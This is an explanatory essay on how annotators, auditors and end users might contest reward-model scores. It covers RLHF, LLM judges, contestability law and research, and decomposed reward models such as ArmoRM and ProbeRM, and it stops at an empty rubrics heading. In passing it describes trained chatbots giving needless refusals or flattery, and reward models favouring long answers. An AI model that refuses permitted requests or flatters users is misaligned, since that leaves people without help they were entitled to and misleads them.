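# Letting annotators, auditors and end users contest reward model judgments

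## What is a reward model, and whom do its judgments affect?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's response to a prompt, with a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. The system produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more responses like those that scored well. Reward models became a standard tool through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique most people first encountered in ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's appeal to problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can pick the better of two answers even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

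A single score doesn't show why a reward model gave it, so some newer models report separate scores for named qualities, such as accuracy or clarity, and the rule that combines them into one reward. In principle, this breakdown could help people affected by a score dispute it and get it corrected. It is hard to say whether this would work in practice, because no developer appears to offer a full appeal against a reward model's score, and research on appeals mostly concerns other kinds of automated decisions.

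### From comparisons to a trained model

To build a reward model, a developer first pays annotators, often through a specialist data vendor, to read a prompt with two or more responses and mark which response is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical pair. The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Response B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's weakness as a ruler. The human critic preferred A, saying that B contained historical inaccuracies.

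Annotators often answer on a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point version running from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point version from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Meta used the strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. So an annotator who found A slightly clearer and an annotator who found B full of errors leave the same record, with no reason attached. The record also doesn't show whether the preferred response is correct, since both responses may be wrong.

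When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer has to pool their labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts a yes-or-no result, such as a majority vote, with a percentage. If three out of five annotators prefer A, the majority vote records only "A", while the percentage also records the 40% who disagreed. Some of that dissent will be carelessness, but not all of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

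Next, the developer trains the reward model to predict the pooled labels. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole response into a single score. Training adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the annotators. The model in training answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This can continue for thousands or even millions of batches, so the reward model makes far more judgments than the annotators did, and no one could read more than a sample of them. Developers also use reward scores more directly, to pick the best of several candidate responses.

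Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to training a separate reward model, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A developer who uses it has labels that someone could dispute but no reward scores.

### What a score means

The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and converts comparisons into scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

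P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A about the French Revolution scores 2.0 and the other answer scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that an annotator would prefer A is about 69%. Equal scores would give 50%.

During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A and about 1.17 if the annotator chose B. If the choice was B, the training algorithm moves the two scores closer together. One label changes the scores only a little, but many labels that agree can change them enough to reverse their order.

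The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both gives 12.0 and 11.2 and leaves the probability at 69%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the training data give no basis for comparing it with a 1.2 on another prompt. The question of why an answer got 1.2 is not well formed without a second answer to compare it with. The model's training does at least bear on why one answer scored below another for the same prompt.

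Even then, a single score simplifies people's preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind such a score, including that they change while people are labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one. This simplification has practical consequences. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark study by Frick and colleagues as showing that reward models of this kind are brittle proxies for the quality of the models they are used to train.

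### Judges and rubrics

Developers can now often get a reward without a learned model when answers can be checked. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to check the final answers to certain maths problems and test cases to check code. It also describes using a learned reward model for free-form answers and for tasks such as creative writing.

When a rule can't judge a response, a developer can ask a language model to do it. An LLM judge receives instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, and typically writes a short explanation before it gives a score or a choice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call this the default approach for evaluating generated text at scale. Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method for training, too, in the research literature. The reason is mostly price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs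 a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. Leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models.

A judge's written reasons help people contest its verdict less than they might expect, because the reasons can be flawed even when the verdict is correct. In the French Revolution example, the judge picked A, as the human did, but it called both responses factually correct and praised A for its structure, missing the errors that decided the matter for the human critic. Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that 20–30% of the judges' correct choices came with flawed critiques.

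A rubric gives the judge a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a broad move towards such lists in evaluation, training and safety work since about 2023. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts to fill a "Mysteries of the Ancient World" exhibit. Its ten items include hard rules that the response must name exactly five artifacts and convey a sense of intrigue and mystery, and a softer principle that it should be clearly organised. Developers commonly have a language model write a new rubric for each training prompt, including the weight of each item.

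Strong models check rubric items well enough to be useful, but they still make many mistakes over a training run. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), nine models scored above 90 out of 100 for balanced accuracy on research tasks, where human checkers averaged 94.5 against the agreed labels. The models were noisier on coding tasks, where the humans averaged 90.5.

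### Four things a person might contest

"The reward model got it wrong" can mean at least four different things, and they call for different evidence and different repairs.

The narrowest complaint is about a single score. For example, a reward model might give full marks for accuracy to a response that gets its history wrong. A competent reviewer could settle this complaint by checking the response against history books, without having to decide what makes an answer good in general.

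A person can accept every score and still object to the weight given to a criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the standard form of a rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Suppose answer A scores 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for readability, and answer B scores the reverse. With weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for readability, A wins by 3.5 to 2.5. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin, even though the scores for each criterion are the same. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model also makes this trade-off, but nobody chose it, and nobody can look it up because it is spread across the model's parameters.

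People can also contest the criterion itself. A historian might object to rewarding a museum curator's assistant for "intrigue and mystery" at all, since the easiest way to supply mystery is to exaggerate. Reading the response more closely can't answer that objection, because it is about what the rubric should reward. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how LLM judges weigh different qualities, similarly argues that explicit priorities make a judge easier to audit, but that better perception does not settle whose standards the judge should follow.

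The last complaint is about how the scores made the trained model behave. Suppose annotators slightly prefer longer answers. Each of their choices may be defensible, and so may each reward score that copies them, yet a model trained to maximise those scores over a whole training run can become long-winded. Someone who complains about this may have no wrong score to point to. Even someone who gets a wrong score corrected may see no change in the trained model's behaviour, because that score was one of a huge number.

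Breaking the reward into named parts is most directly useful for contesting scores, weights and criteria. It is much less obviously useful for contesting behaviour, which is what most people will want to complain about.

### Annotators, auditors and end users

Annotators see the prompt, the responses and the developer's instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases. They don't need to see reward scores to do the work, and the reward model doesn't exist yet when the first labels come in. They stand to lose their say and sometimes their place on the project. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne reports that they also used a soft cut-off for annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's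 researchers that year did not filter on agreement and banned only a few people for very poor work.

A model could replace the researchers in that comparison. Once a reward model or an LLM judge exists, a developer can grade annotators by how often they match it, or overrule their labels where they don't. An annotator who disagrees because the model is wrong then looks the same in the agreement figures as one who wasn't paying attention. How much an annotator's disagreement should count depends on why the developer hired annotators. Coyne notes that if they only stand in for the designers, the designers have no reason not to overrule them.

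Auditors may be a developer's own staff, outside researchers or regulators. One odd score rarely matters to them, because they look for patterns that show up only across many judgments, such as a bias toward long or flattering answers. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch ran Google's Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and found that it caught 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, a difference that no single verdict could have revealed.

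Auditors need access to find such problems, and they have little of it. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its annotators received. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but not how that document translates into instructions for annotators. An auditor with too little access risks vouching for a system with a fault that nobody outside the company could have found, and most of the harm falls on the people who relied on the audit.

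End users see only the trained model's behaviour. They may get a confident wrong answer, a needless refusal or flattery, but they can't tell which training signal encouraged it. Many products collect users' reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by asking them to choose between two responses. Some developers use this feedback in training, while others use it only to compare models. Either way, developers treat the feedback as data and don't give the user a decision or an explanation in response.

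Even with better access, users may have no reward judgment to contest. Unless the product scores candidate responses before showing one, the reward model never scored the answer the user is unhappy with. It scored other responses earlier, during training. Somebody else then has to work out which of those scores, if any, caused the behaviour the user is complaining about.

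## What must a person know and be able to do to contest an automated decision?

Research on contesting automated decisions developed around loans, job applications and welfare payments, where one identifiable decision goes against one identifiable person. Researchers have worked out in some detail what that person needs to challenge the decision, and an explanation is only part of it.

### Broad and narrow definitions

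Scholars disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) takes a broad view. Drawing on a review of research from 2016 to 2021, it calls an AI system contestable if the system stays open to human intervention throughout its life, from the first design decisions to daily use. The people affected need a procedural relationship with the system's operators that lets them make arguments and get a reply that addresses their own case. The paper proposes five features for the system, including explanations, channels for requesting human review and tools that let outsiders inspect it. It also proposes six practices for the developer, such as debating with affected groups how to represent them in data before training a model. The framework is preliminary, and the paper leaves testing it to later work. The paper also suggests that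 a developer could connect people's challenges to the reward that trains the system, which comes close to contesting a reward model.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability much more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" as shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure. The challenger is a layperson, perhaps with expert help, contesting one past decision in which no human had the final say. The information doesn't have to be an explanation. For example, if a lender's model made a very uncertain prediction about whether an applicant would repay, knowing that helps the applicant's case even though it doesn't explain the decision.

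Huang and Grote reach this definition by separating contestability from two other purposes of explanations. When a company uses a model to filter job applications, justification is about whether it should use the model at all. That depends on the model's overall track record and on whether its use is fair and legitimate, and the company and its experts carry the burden of proof. Recourse is advice for next time. The company tells a rejected applicant that one more internship would have secured an interview, and the applicant accepts the rejection as sound and looks for an internship. Contestability is about a past rejection that the applicant thinks was a mistake. The applicant has to produce the evidence, and the company may prefer not to find out.

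Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard (enough evidence to start a review) from an overturn standard (enough to reverse the decision), and they base their definition of contestability on the first. That seems sensible, since a layperson can rarely prove a model wrong from the outside. But a decision can then be contestable in their sense even if it is upheld in every review.

The narrow definition makes it possible to check whether a particular explanation is adequate, but it leaves out the people who never appeal. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, described in *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), shows why this matters. For four years the government raised debts automatically by matching welfare payments against tax returns, and pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. Some went to a tribunal and won, but this did nothing for the many who never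 appealed. The government kept using the system and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action.

### Appeals and interactive systems

The main part of that study examines what organisations expect contestability to involve. In 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper with eight voluntary principles for AI, one of them contestability, and invited comments. It later released 116 submissions, and Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or something similar. Most treated contestability as an appeal after the fact, much like an appeal against a human decision, starting with a complaint to the organisation and then perhaps going to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Only a few, including one from the AI Now Institute, considered building the process into the system itself. Several insisted on a human reviewer. National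 Australia Bank objected that a human who remakes a decision may be biased and that the result may not be reproducible.

Universities and businesses wrote most of these submissions, and the people most exposed to automated decisions are barely represented. So the study is better evidence of what institutions are used to than of what works. Still, the submissions spell out the steps of an appeal. A person has to know that there has been a decision and that they can challenge it. They need enough explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, then a clear route to a reviewer, and finally a new decision or some other outcome. No submission gave any detail about how to reach a reviewer.

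*Designing for Contestation* (2021) points out that designers also use "contestability" to describe software that expert users can question and correct as they work, so that user and software together make better decisions. An appeal, by contrast, is for the person affected by the decision, who may never use the system. That person needs reasons and a reviewer with the power to act on a mistake. Australian administrative law offers a model. Someone affected by a government decision can request a statement of the factual findings, the evidence and the reasons. A merits review can then replace the decision with a new one, whereas a court on judicial review can only examine whether the process was lawful and send the decision back.

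The same person can be both an expert user and a decision subject. One of the systems that inspired the interactive approach evaluates psychotherapists, who also use it as experts. Annotators are arguably in the same position, because they help build the reward model and may lose work for disagreeing with it.

### The Houston teachers

An explanation may be of little use to someone who cannot check it, as a dispute over teachers' jobs in Texas shows. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS took the difference between the test-score growth of a teacher's students and the statewide average, and divided it by its standard error. The district used the resulting score to place each teacher in one of five categories. A score of −2.01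 put a teacher in the lowest category but −1.99 did not, though an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between the two. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students who counted towards their scores. It could not give them the equations or source code, because SAS kept those secret from the district too. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert tried to reproduce them and failed, despite having far more access to the code than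 any teacher had. The district did not check the scores it received from SAS.

Even a teacher who found a mistake would not have had it corrected promptly. The district had told teachers that changing one person's information would require paying to reanalyze the entire district, which might change everyone else's results. The court concluded that each score's accuracy depended on the accuracy of all the others, so a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone's.

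The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after someone had destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled that due process required a chance to test the samples, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. The Houston court agreed with the teachers that the same principle applied to their scores. The court added that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district would then have to give up the policy.

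The teachers won only the chance to take their claim about unfair procedure to trial, and the court dismissed all their other claims. It treated whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, from the right data and with working software, as a separate question from whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching. The teachers could continue with their complaint that they had no way to check the calculation. They lost the argument that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise measures.

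The two sides settled later that year. The teachers' union AFT reported in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district had agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

Houston's appraisal already divided a teacher's score into named components, but this was not enough to make the score contestable. In 2014–15, instructional practice had a weight of 50%, student performance 30% and professional expectations 20%. A teacher could see from this breakdown that student performance had lowered her score, but she could not check whether that component was correct. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of instructional practice into line with the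 EVAAS scores. If so, the instructional practice component partly duplicated the student performance component. The district denied this, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. In those 120, challengers who got access to evidence, such as the system's inputs and outputs, succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with access, the success rate was 94% with a detailed explanation and 94% with none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

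Stewart acknowledges that these numbers can't establish that access causes challengers to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may itself get a challenger access. The coding adds to the problem because one researcher classified every case and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. That rule tends to put well-founded cases in the group with access. The claim that a good explanation can't replace evidence is more modest and more plausible, but only four cases and the example of Houston directly support it.

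### Three grounds for a challenge

Counterfactual explanations, which get the most attention in this debate, describe how a decision would have changed if some fact had been different. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. These explanations are easy to generate, don't require anyone to inspect the model's internals, and make sense to people with no training. Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactuals also help people contest decisions, and consider three grounds that a challenger might have.

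One ground for contesting a decision is that it depended on an inadmissible feature, meaning something that should not have counted. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after employers' screening software took account of his results on a personality test. To contest those decisions on this ground, he would have to show that he would have got an interview with better test results. He would also have to show that his illness lowered his results and had no bearing on the work. Other cases need less argument. For example, it may be enough to show that an applicant would have got an interview if they had been white.

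A challenger can also accept that the model uses reasonable features and argue that its pattern doesn't fit their case. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that gives a vegan named Yaojun a high risk rating for chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not have had this rating if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him the pattern. He has to supply the medical knowledge to argue that it doesn't apply to him, even though the model may be right 95% of the time.

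Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding plain input errors. Suppose a bank turns down Aisha's mortgage application because its records give the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would discover the mistake if the bank happened to tell her that a ratio below some figure would have got her approved, and she knew that hers was already lower. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal the error. The bank could simply show her the record and ask whether it was correct.

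Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic about counterfactuals. Suppose a bank's model rejects one applicant but would approve another who is almost identical. If the two should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but that could be the one it would approve. And sometimes a small difference should change the decision, as it does between applicants aged 17 and 18. So the counterfactual shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near this case. Most models do, so this is no reason to reverse the decision.

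They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. Two match Huang and Grote's examples. One is proof that the model's information about the person was wrong, as with Aisha. The other is relevant facts that the model didn't use, such as Yaojun's diagnosis. A student accused of cheating could likewise produce early drafts of the essay.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 70 of 100 such models would reject an applicant and 30 would approve, then 30% of them are wrong if rejection is correct, and 70% are wrong if approval is correct. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, assuming that the information about the applicant is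 accurate and nobody has a reason to prefer one model over another. That is a good reason to review the decision but a weaker reason to reverse it, since most of the models would still reject the applicant.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that meets an overturn standard, while Huang and Grote require only a triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections and consider only whether a decision is accurate by the decision-maker's own standards. In a discrimination case, the dependence on race is itself the wrong, even if the prediction was accurate. A counterfactual that reveals this dependence is therefore direct evidence of the wrong, unlike a counterfactual about income.

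### Letting the challenger choose the questions

Any decision has many true counterfactual explanations. A rejected applicant might have got the job with another year's experience, a doctorate, or a different race. To do better next time, the applicant usually needs to know about something they can change, but to contest the decision they often need to know about something they can't, such as the role of race. An organisation that offers only one explanation can, intentionally or not, choose one that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge.

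Providing every counterfactual explanation isn't realistic. Huang and Grote give an example of an applicant who would have got an interview if they had been a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender had been different. Checking each feature separately would miss this. If each of n suspect features has one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to try, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

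Huang and Grote propose letting challengers test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could test whether the personality test mattered and then whether his race did, instead of being told that a doctorate would have helped. Challengers also know things about themselves that the organisation doesn't, though they may not realise which of them matter. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with a headache who can't tell which habit is causing it until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest that a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could ask such questions and help the challenger choose which counterfactuals to test.

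Stewart works out a similar proposal in more detail. A person would have 30 days to request access to a test system, which would have to run the same version of the model that made the decision. Stewart's example is Maria, who is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring screen with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the rejection. Stewart suggests a limit of 50 queries, of which 10 to 15 would cover the standard protected characteristics. Fifty queries would be enough to test every combination of changes to five features with one alternative each (31 queries), but not to six (63 queries).

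The organisation limits queries partly because someone with enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. But each query it withholds makes the challenger more likely to miss the evidence. Huang and Grote see no general solution and would set the balance according to what is at stake.

The financial cost is harder to estimate. Stewart points to credit-report disputes, which cost $5–10 each to handle, and requests for personal data under European law, which cost €15–50. Stewart guesses that the testing system would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deployment. Those comparisons leave out the cost of a case worker who understands the model, the law and the subject. Expertise may be the main bottleneck. Stewart notes that in US housing, trained testers, rather than people seeking homes, look for discrimination. Huang and Grote leave open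 how much cost would be tolerable. Neither proposal has been tried, so it is not known whether laypeople would find the evidence they need.

### The same grounds for a reward judgment

The three grounds seem to have counterparts in reward modeling, but this is an inference, because Behm, Yaojun and Aisha all face decisions about themselves, while a reward model judges a piece of text.

A feature would be inadmissible if the developer's own criteria gave no reason to reward it. Suppose an annotator suspects that a reward model ranked the longer of two answers first because of its length. The annotator could cut the padding, keep every fact, and see whether the ranking flips. If it does, that would probably be enough to trigger a review. Before overturning the judgment, a reviewer would need to check that the annotator had cut only padding.

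A pattern that is usually sound can also be wrong for a particular case. A reward model might have learned to prefer medical answers that tell the user to see a doctor. That is usually good advice, but it is useless to a doctor asking about a dose. Querying the model could reveal this preference, but the person contesting the judgment would still need to know enough medicine to explain why it shouldn't apply.

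Input errors could occur when an LLM judge receives a cut-off response, an outdated reference answer or the rubric for another prompt. As with Aisha's mortgage, the quickest way to find such an error would be to show the challenger exactly what the judge received. The challenger could easily miss it with only component scores, because a low mark for accuracy looks the same whether the mistake is in the response or the reference answer.

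## What does a decomposed reward explanation show?

A decomposed reward explanation consists of component scores and the rule that combines them into one reward. An annotator who disputes a ranking can ask which component decided it. The usefulness of the answer depends on where the component scores come from and whether the annotator can see the rule, and existing designs differ a lot on both.

### Rewards as sums of named parts

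The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In games, the reward is often already a sum. Erwig, Fern and colleagues use a game in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* whose total reward combines a reward for each fruit and a penalty for lightning. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers first split rewards like this to speed up learning, and only later to explain an agent's choices.

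An agent normally receives only the total. In a racing game, it may then be unclear whether the agent swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave the agent the parts as well. If C is the set of reward types, the reward for taking action a in situation s is

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), summed over every type c in C.

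The agent chooses by estimating the total future reward from each action, and this estimate splits into parts in the same way. To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, the researchers subtract the other action's parts from the preferred action's, type by type, and call the result a reward difference explanation. For the racing game, it might show that swerving loses 2 points of progress but avoids 5 points of crash penalty. If there are many reward types, they show only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which they call a minimal sufficient explanation. Later researchers often combined these displays with other kinds of explanation, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

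The components can be misleading even when the agent acts on their sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older learning method in a small game with treasure, gold, monsters and cliffs. The agent reached the square directly below the treasure, then walked into a wall until the game ended. The component estimates revealed that this happened because the method had trained each component separately. The gold estimate was calculated as if the agent would go for the gold next, which it never did. The researchers fixed this by training every component on the action that the whole agent would take. They could measure the error because the game was small enough to calculate the correct values, which is not possible for a reward model.

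A game's designer writes the parts of the reward, so they add up to the true reward by definition. Nobody has written down the true parts of the reward for a good answer about the French Revolution, so a reward model has to learn estimates of them from people's ratings. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) argues that even for ordinary agents, people can't act on a breakdown of the reward alone. It suggests also tracing which training experiences shaped each part.

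### ArmoRM: weights that change with the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) introduced ArmoRM, an early decomposed reward model for language models. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a response whose high score is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Someone who saw that split would suspect a bias towards long answers and, if they could also change it, could make the score depend on helpfulness alone.

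ArmoRM works in three steps. A language model reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns its internal representation into scores for 19 attributes, such as correctness, honesty and code readability. Next, the model subtracts a penalty for verbosity from each attribute score. Finally, a small network reads the prompt alone and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. In symbols,

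reward = Σ g_i(prompt) × (r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity),

where r_i is the score on attribute i, g_i is its weight and λ_i sets the size of its penalty. The weights vary because safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with maths. Nobody sets them by hand. The network learns them from preference comparisons. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its language model.

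With access to all these numbers, a challenger could account exactly for the gap between two responses' scores. The weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for both responses, and the gap is the sum of 19 weighted differences. But the challenger could not see why the network produced those weights, because it has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and does not follow a written policy.

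The verbosity penalty is easy to overlook. If a response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity, and λ is 0.5, helpfulness enters the sum as 0.5 (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6), not 0.8. Each λ was chosen so that the adjusted scores would not correlate with verbosity across a reference dataset. That choice does not take into account whether a particular prompt needed a long answer, so a person whose long answer lost would have good reason to ask for the penalties as well as the scores.

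The attribute names also explain less than they appear to. The ratings came from eight datasets, two of which included ratings for helpfulness. About 200 annotators in the United States gave the helpfulness ratings in one dataset, and GPT-4 gave them in the other. The researchers kept the two as separate attributes because the raters had followed different rubrics. So a challenger who learns that a response lost on helpfulness still has to find out whose idea of helpfulness was applied. At least two of the other attributes are ratings of overall quality, which explain no more than a single score would.

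### ProbeRM: five scores, averaged equally

ProbeRM, a reward model from November 2026, has a much simpler rule. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol write rubrics for 70 pairs of responses, revising each rubric until a separate judge that followed it picked the preferred response. This worked for 68 pairs. They condensed the resulting rubrics into 25 criteria, five for each of five components: accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context and tone. Two teacher models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, then each scored 20,000 responses from 1 to 5 on every component, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

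They also trained an ordinary reward model on about 95,000 preference pairs and froze it. On top of it they fitted five linear probes, one for each component. A probe multiplies every number in the frozen model's internal representation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 1 and 5. The reward is the plain average:

reward = (accuracy + compliance + clarity + coverage + fidelity) / 5.

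Each component therefore contributes exactly one fifth of its score, whatever the prompt.

Keeping the components separate did not make the rankings worse. The researchers also trained a single probe on the same internal representation to predict the average of the five teacher scores. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the single probe averaged 66.42% and the five separate probes 67.04%. The gain was 1.08 points for the larger model but only 0.17 for the smaller one, so this is stronger evidence that decomposition does no harm to the rankings than that it improves them. The ordinary reward model without any probes averaged 61.86%, so most of ProbeRM's improvement came from the teacher scores and the richer representation, and little from the split. The benchmarks also test only which response ranks higher, so a good result doesn't show that any individual component is accurate.

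A challenger could check ProbeRM's arithmetic by hand, but, as the Houston teachers found, that would not show whether the component scores are right. A clarity score of 3.0 covers logical order, wording, explanation of terms, concision and formatting, and nothing shows which of these lowered the score. The model gives no written reasons. Its accuracy score is a prediction of how two language models would have marked the response, and the probe does not look up facts. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot audit or reproduce the scores from GPT-6.1-Sol, because it is a closed model.

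The criteria also overlap. Padding can violate a compliance criterion about irrelevant material, a clarity criterion about filler and a coverage criterion about overloading the reader. One fault could then lower three of the five scores, and a reader would not see this from the equal weights.

ProbeRM can also score a cut-off response, one of the input errors described earlier. When a prompt and response together exceed 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the model keeps the first 512 and the last 3,584 and drops the middle. A long report could lose marks for coverage because the model never received the pages that covered the topic.

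### Concept bottlenecks: scores with uncertainty

A concept bottleneck model predicts human-readable concepts, then uses only those concepts to make its decision. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the concepts should explain the decision well because all the information has to pass through them. A person can also override a concept. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a detector reports dots on unmarked skin and a person corrects it.

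Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) applied this design to reward models in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. They criticised ArmoRM for repeating concepts and for relying on ratings spread unevenly across datasets. Their model combines ten concepts, including correctness, safety and readability, using weights that depend on the prompt. To produce the training labels, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the better of two responses on each concept.

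Their model also estimates the uncertainty of each concept score, which could help a challenger. Suppose it scores A's clarity 0.4 above B's, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each score. If the two errors are independent, as the model assumes, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so under the model B has about a 29% chance of being the clearer response. Like the uncertain loan prediction in Huang and Grote's example, this uncertainty could support a request for review.

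The bottleneck shows how concept scores combine into a reward, but not how the neural network turns the text into those scores. Its formula also allows negative weights, unlike ArmoRM's, so a better readability score could in principle lower the reward.

Laguna and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which concept labels to collect. The best method improved concept accuracy faster than random selection did, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. A reward model can therefore pick winners equally well with better or worse explanations. Developers who run only the usual ranking tests would miss errors in the explanations, which anyone contesting a component has to rely on.

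### Rubrics: verdicts with written reasons

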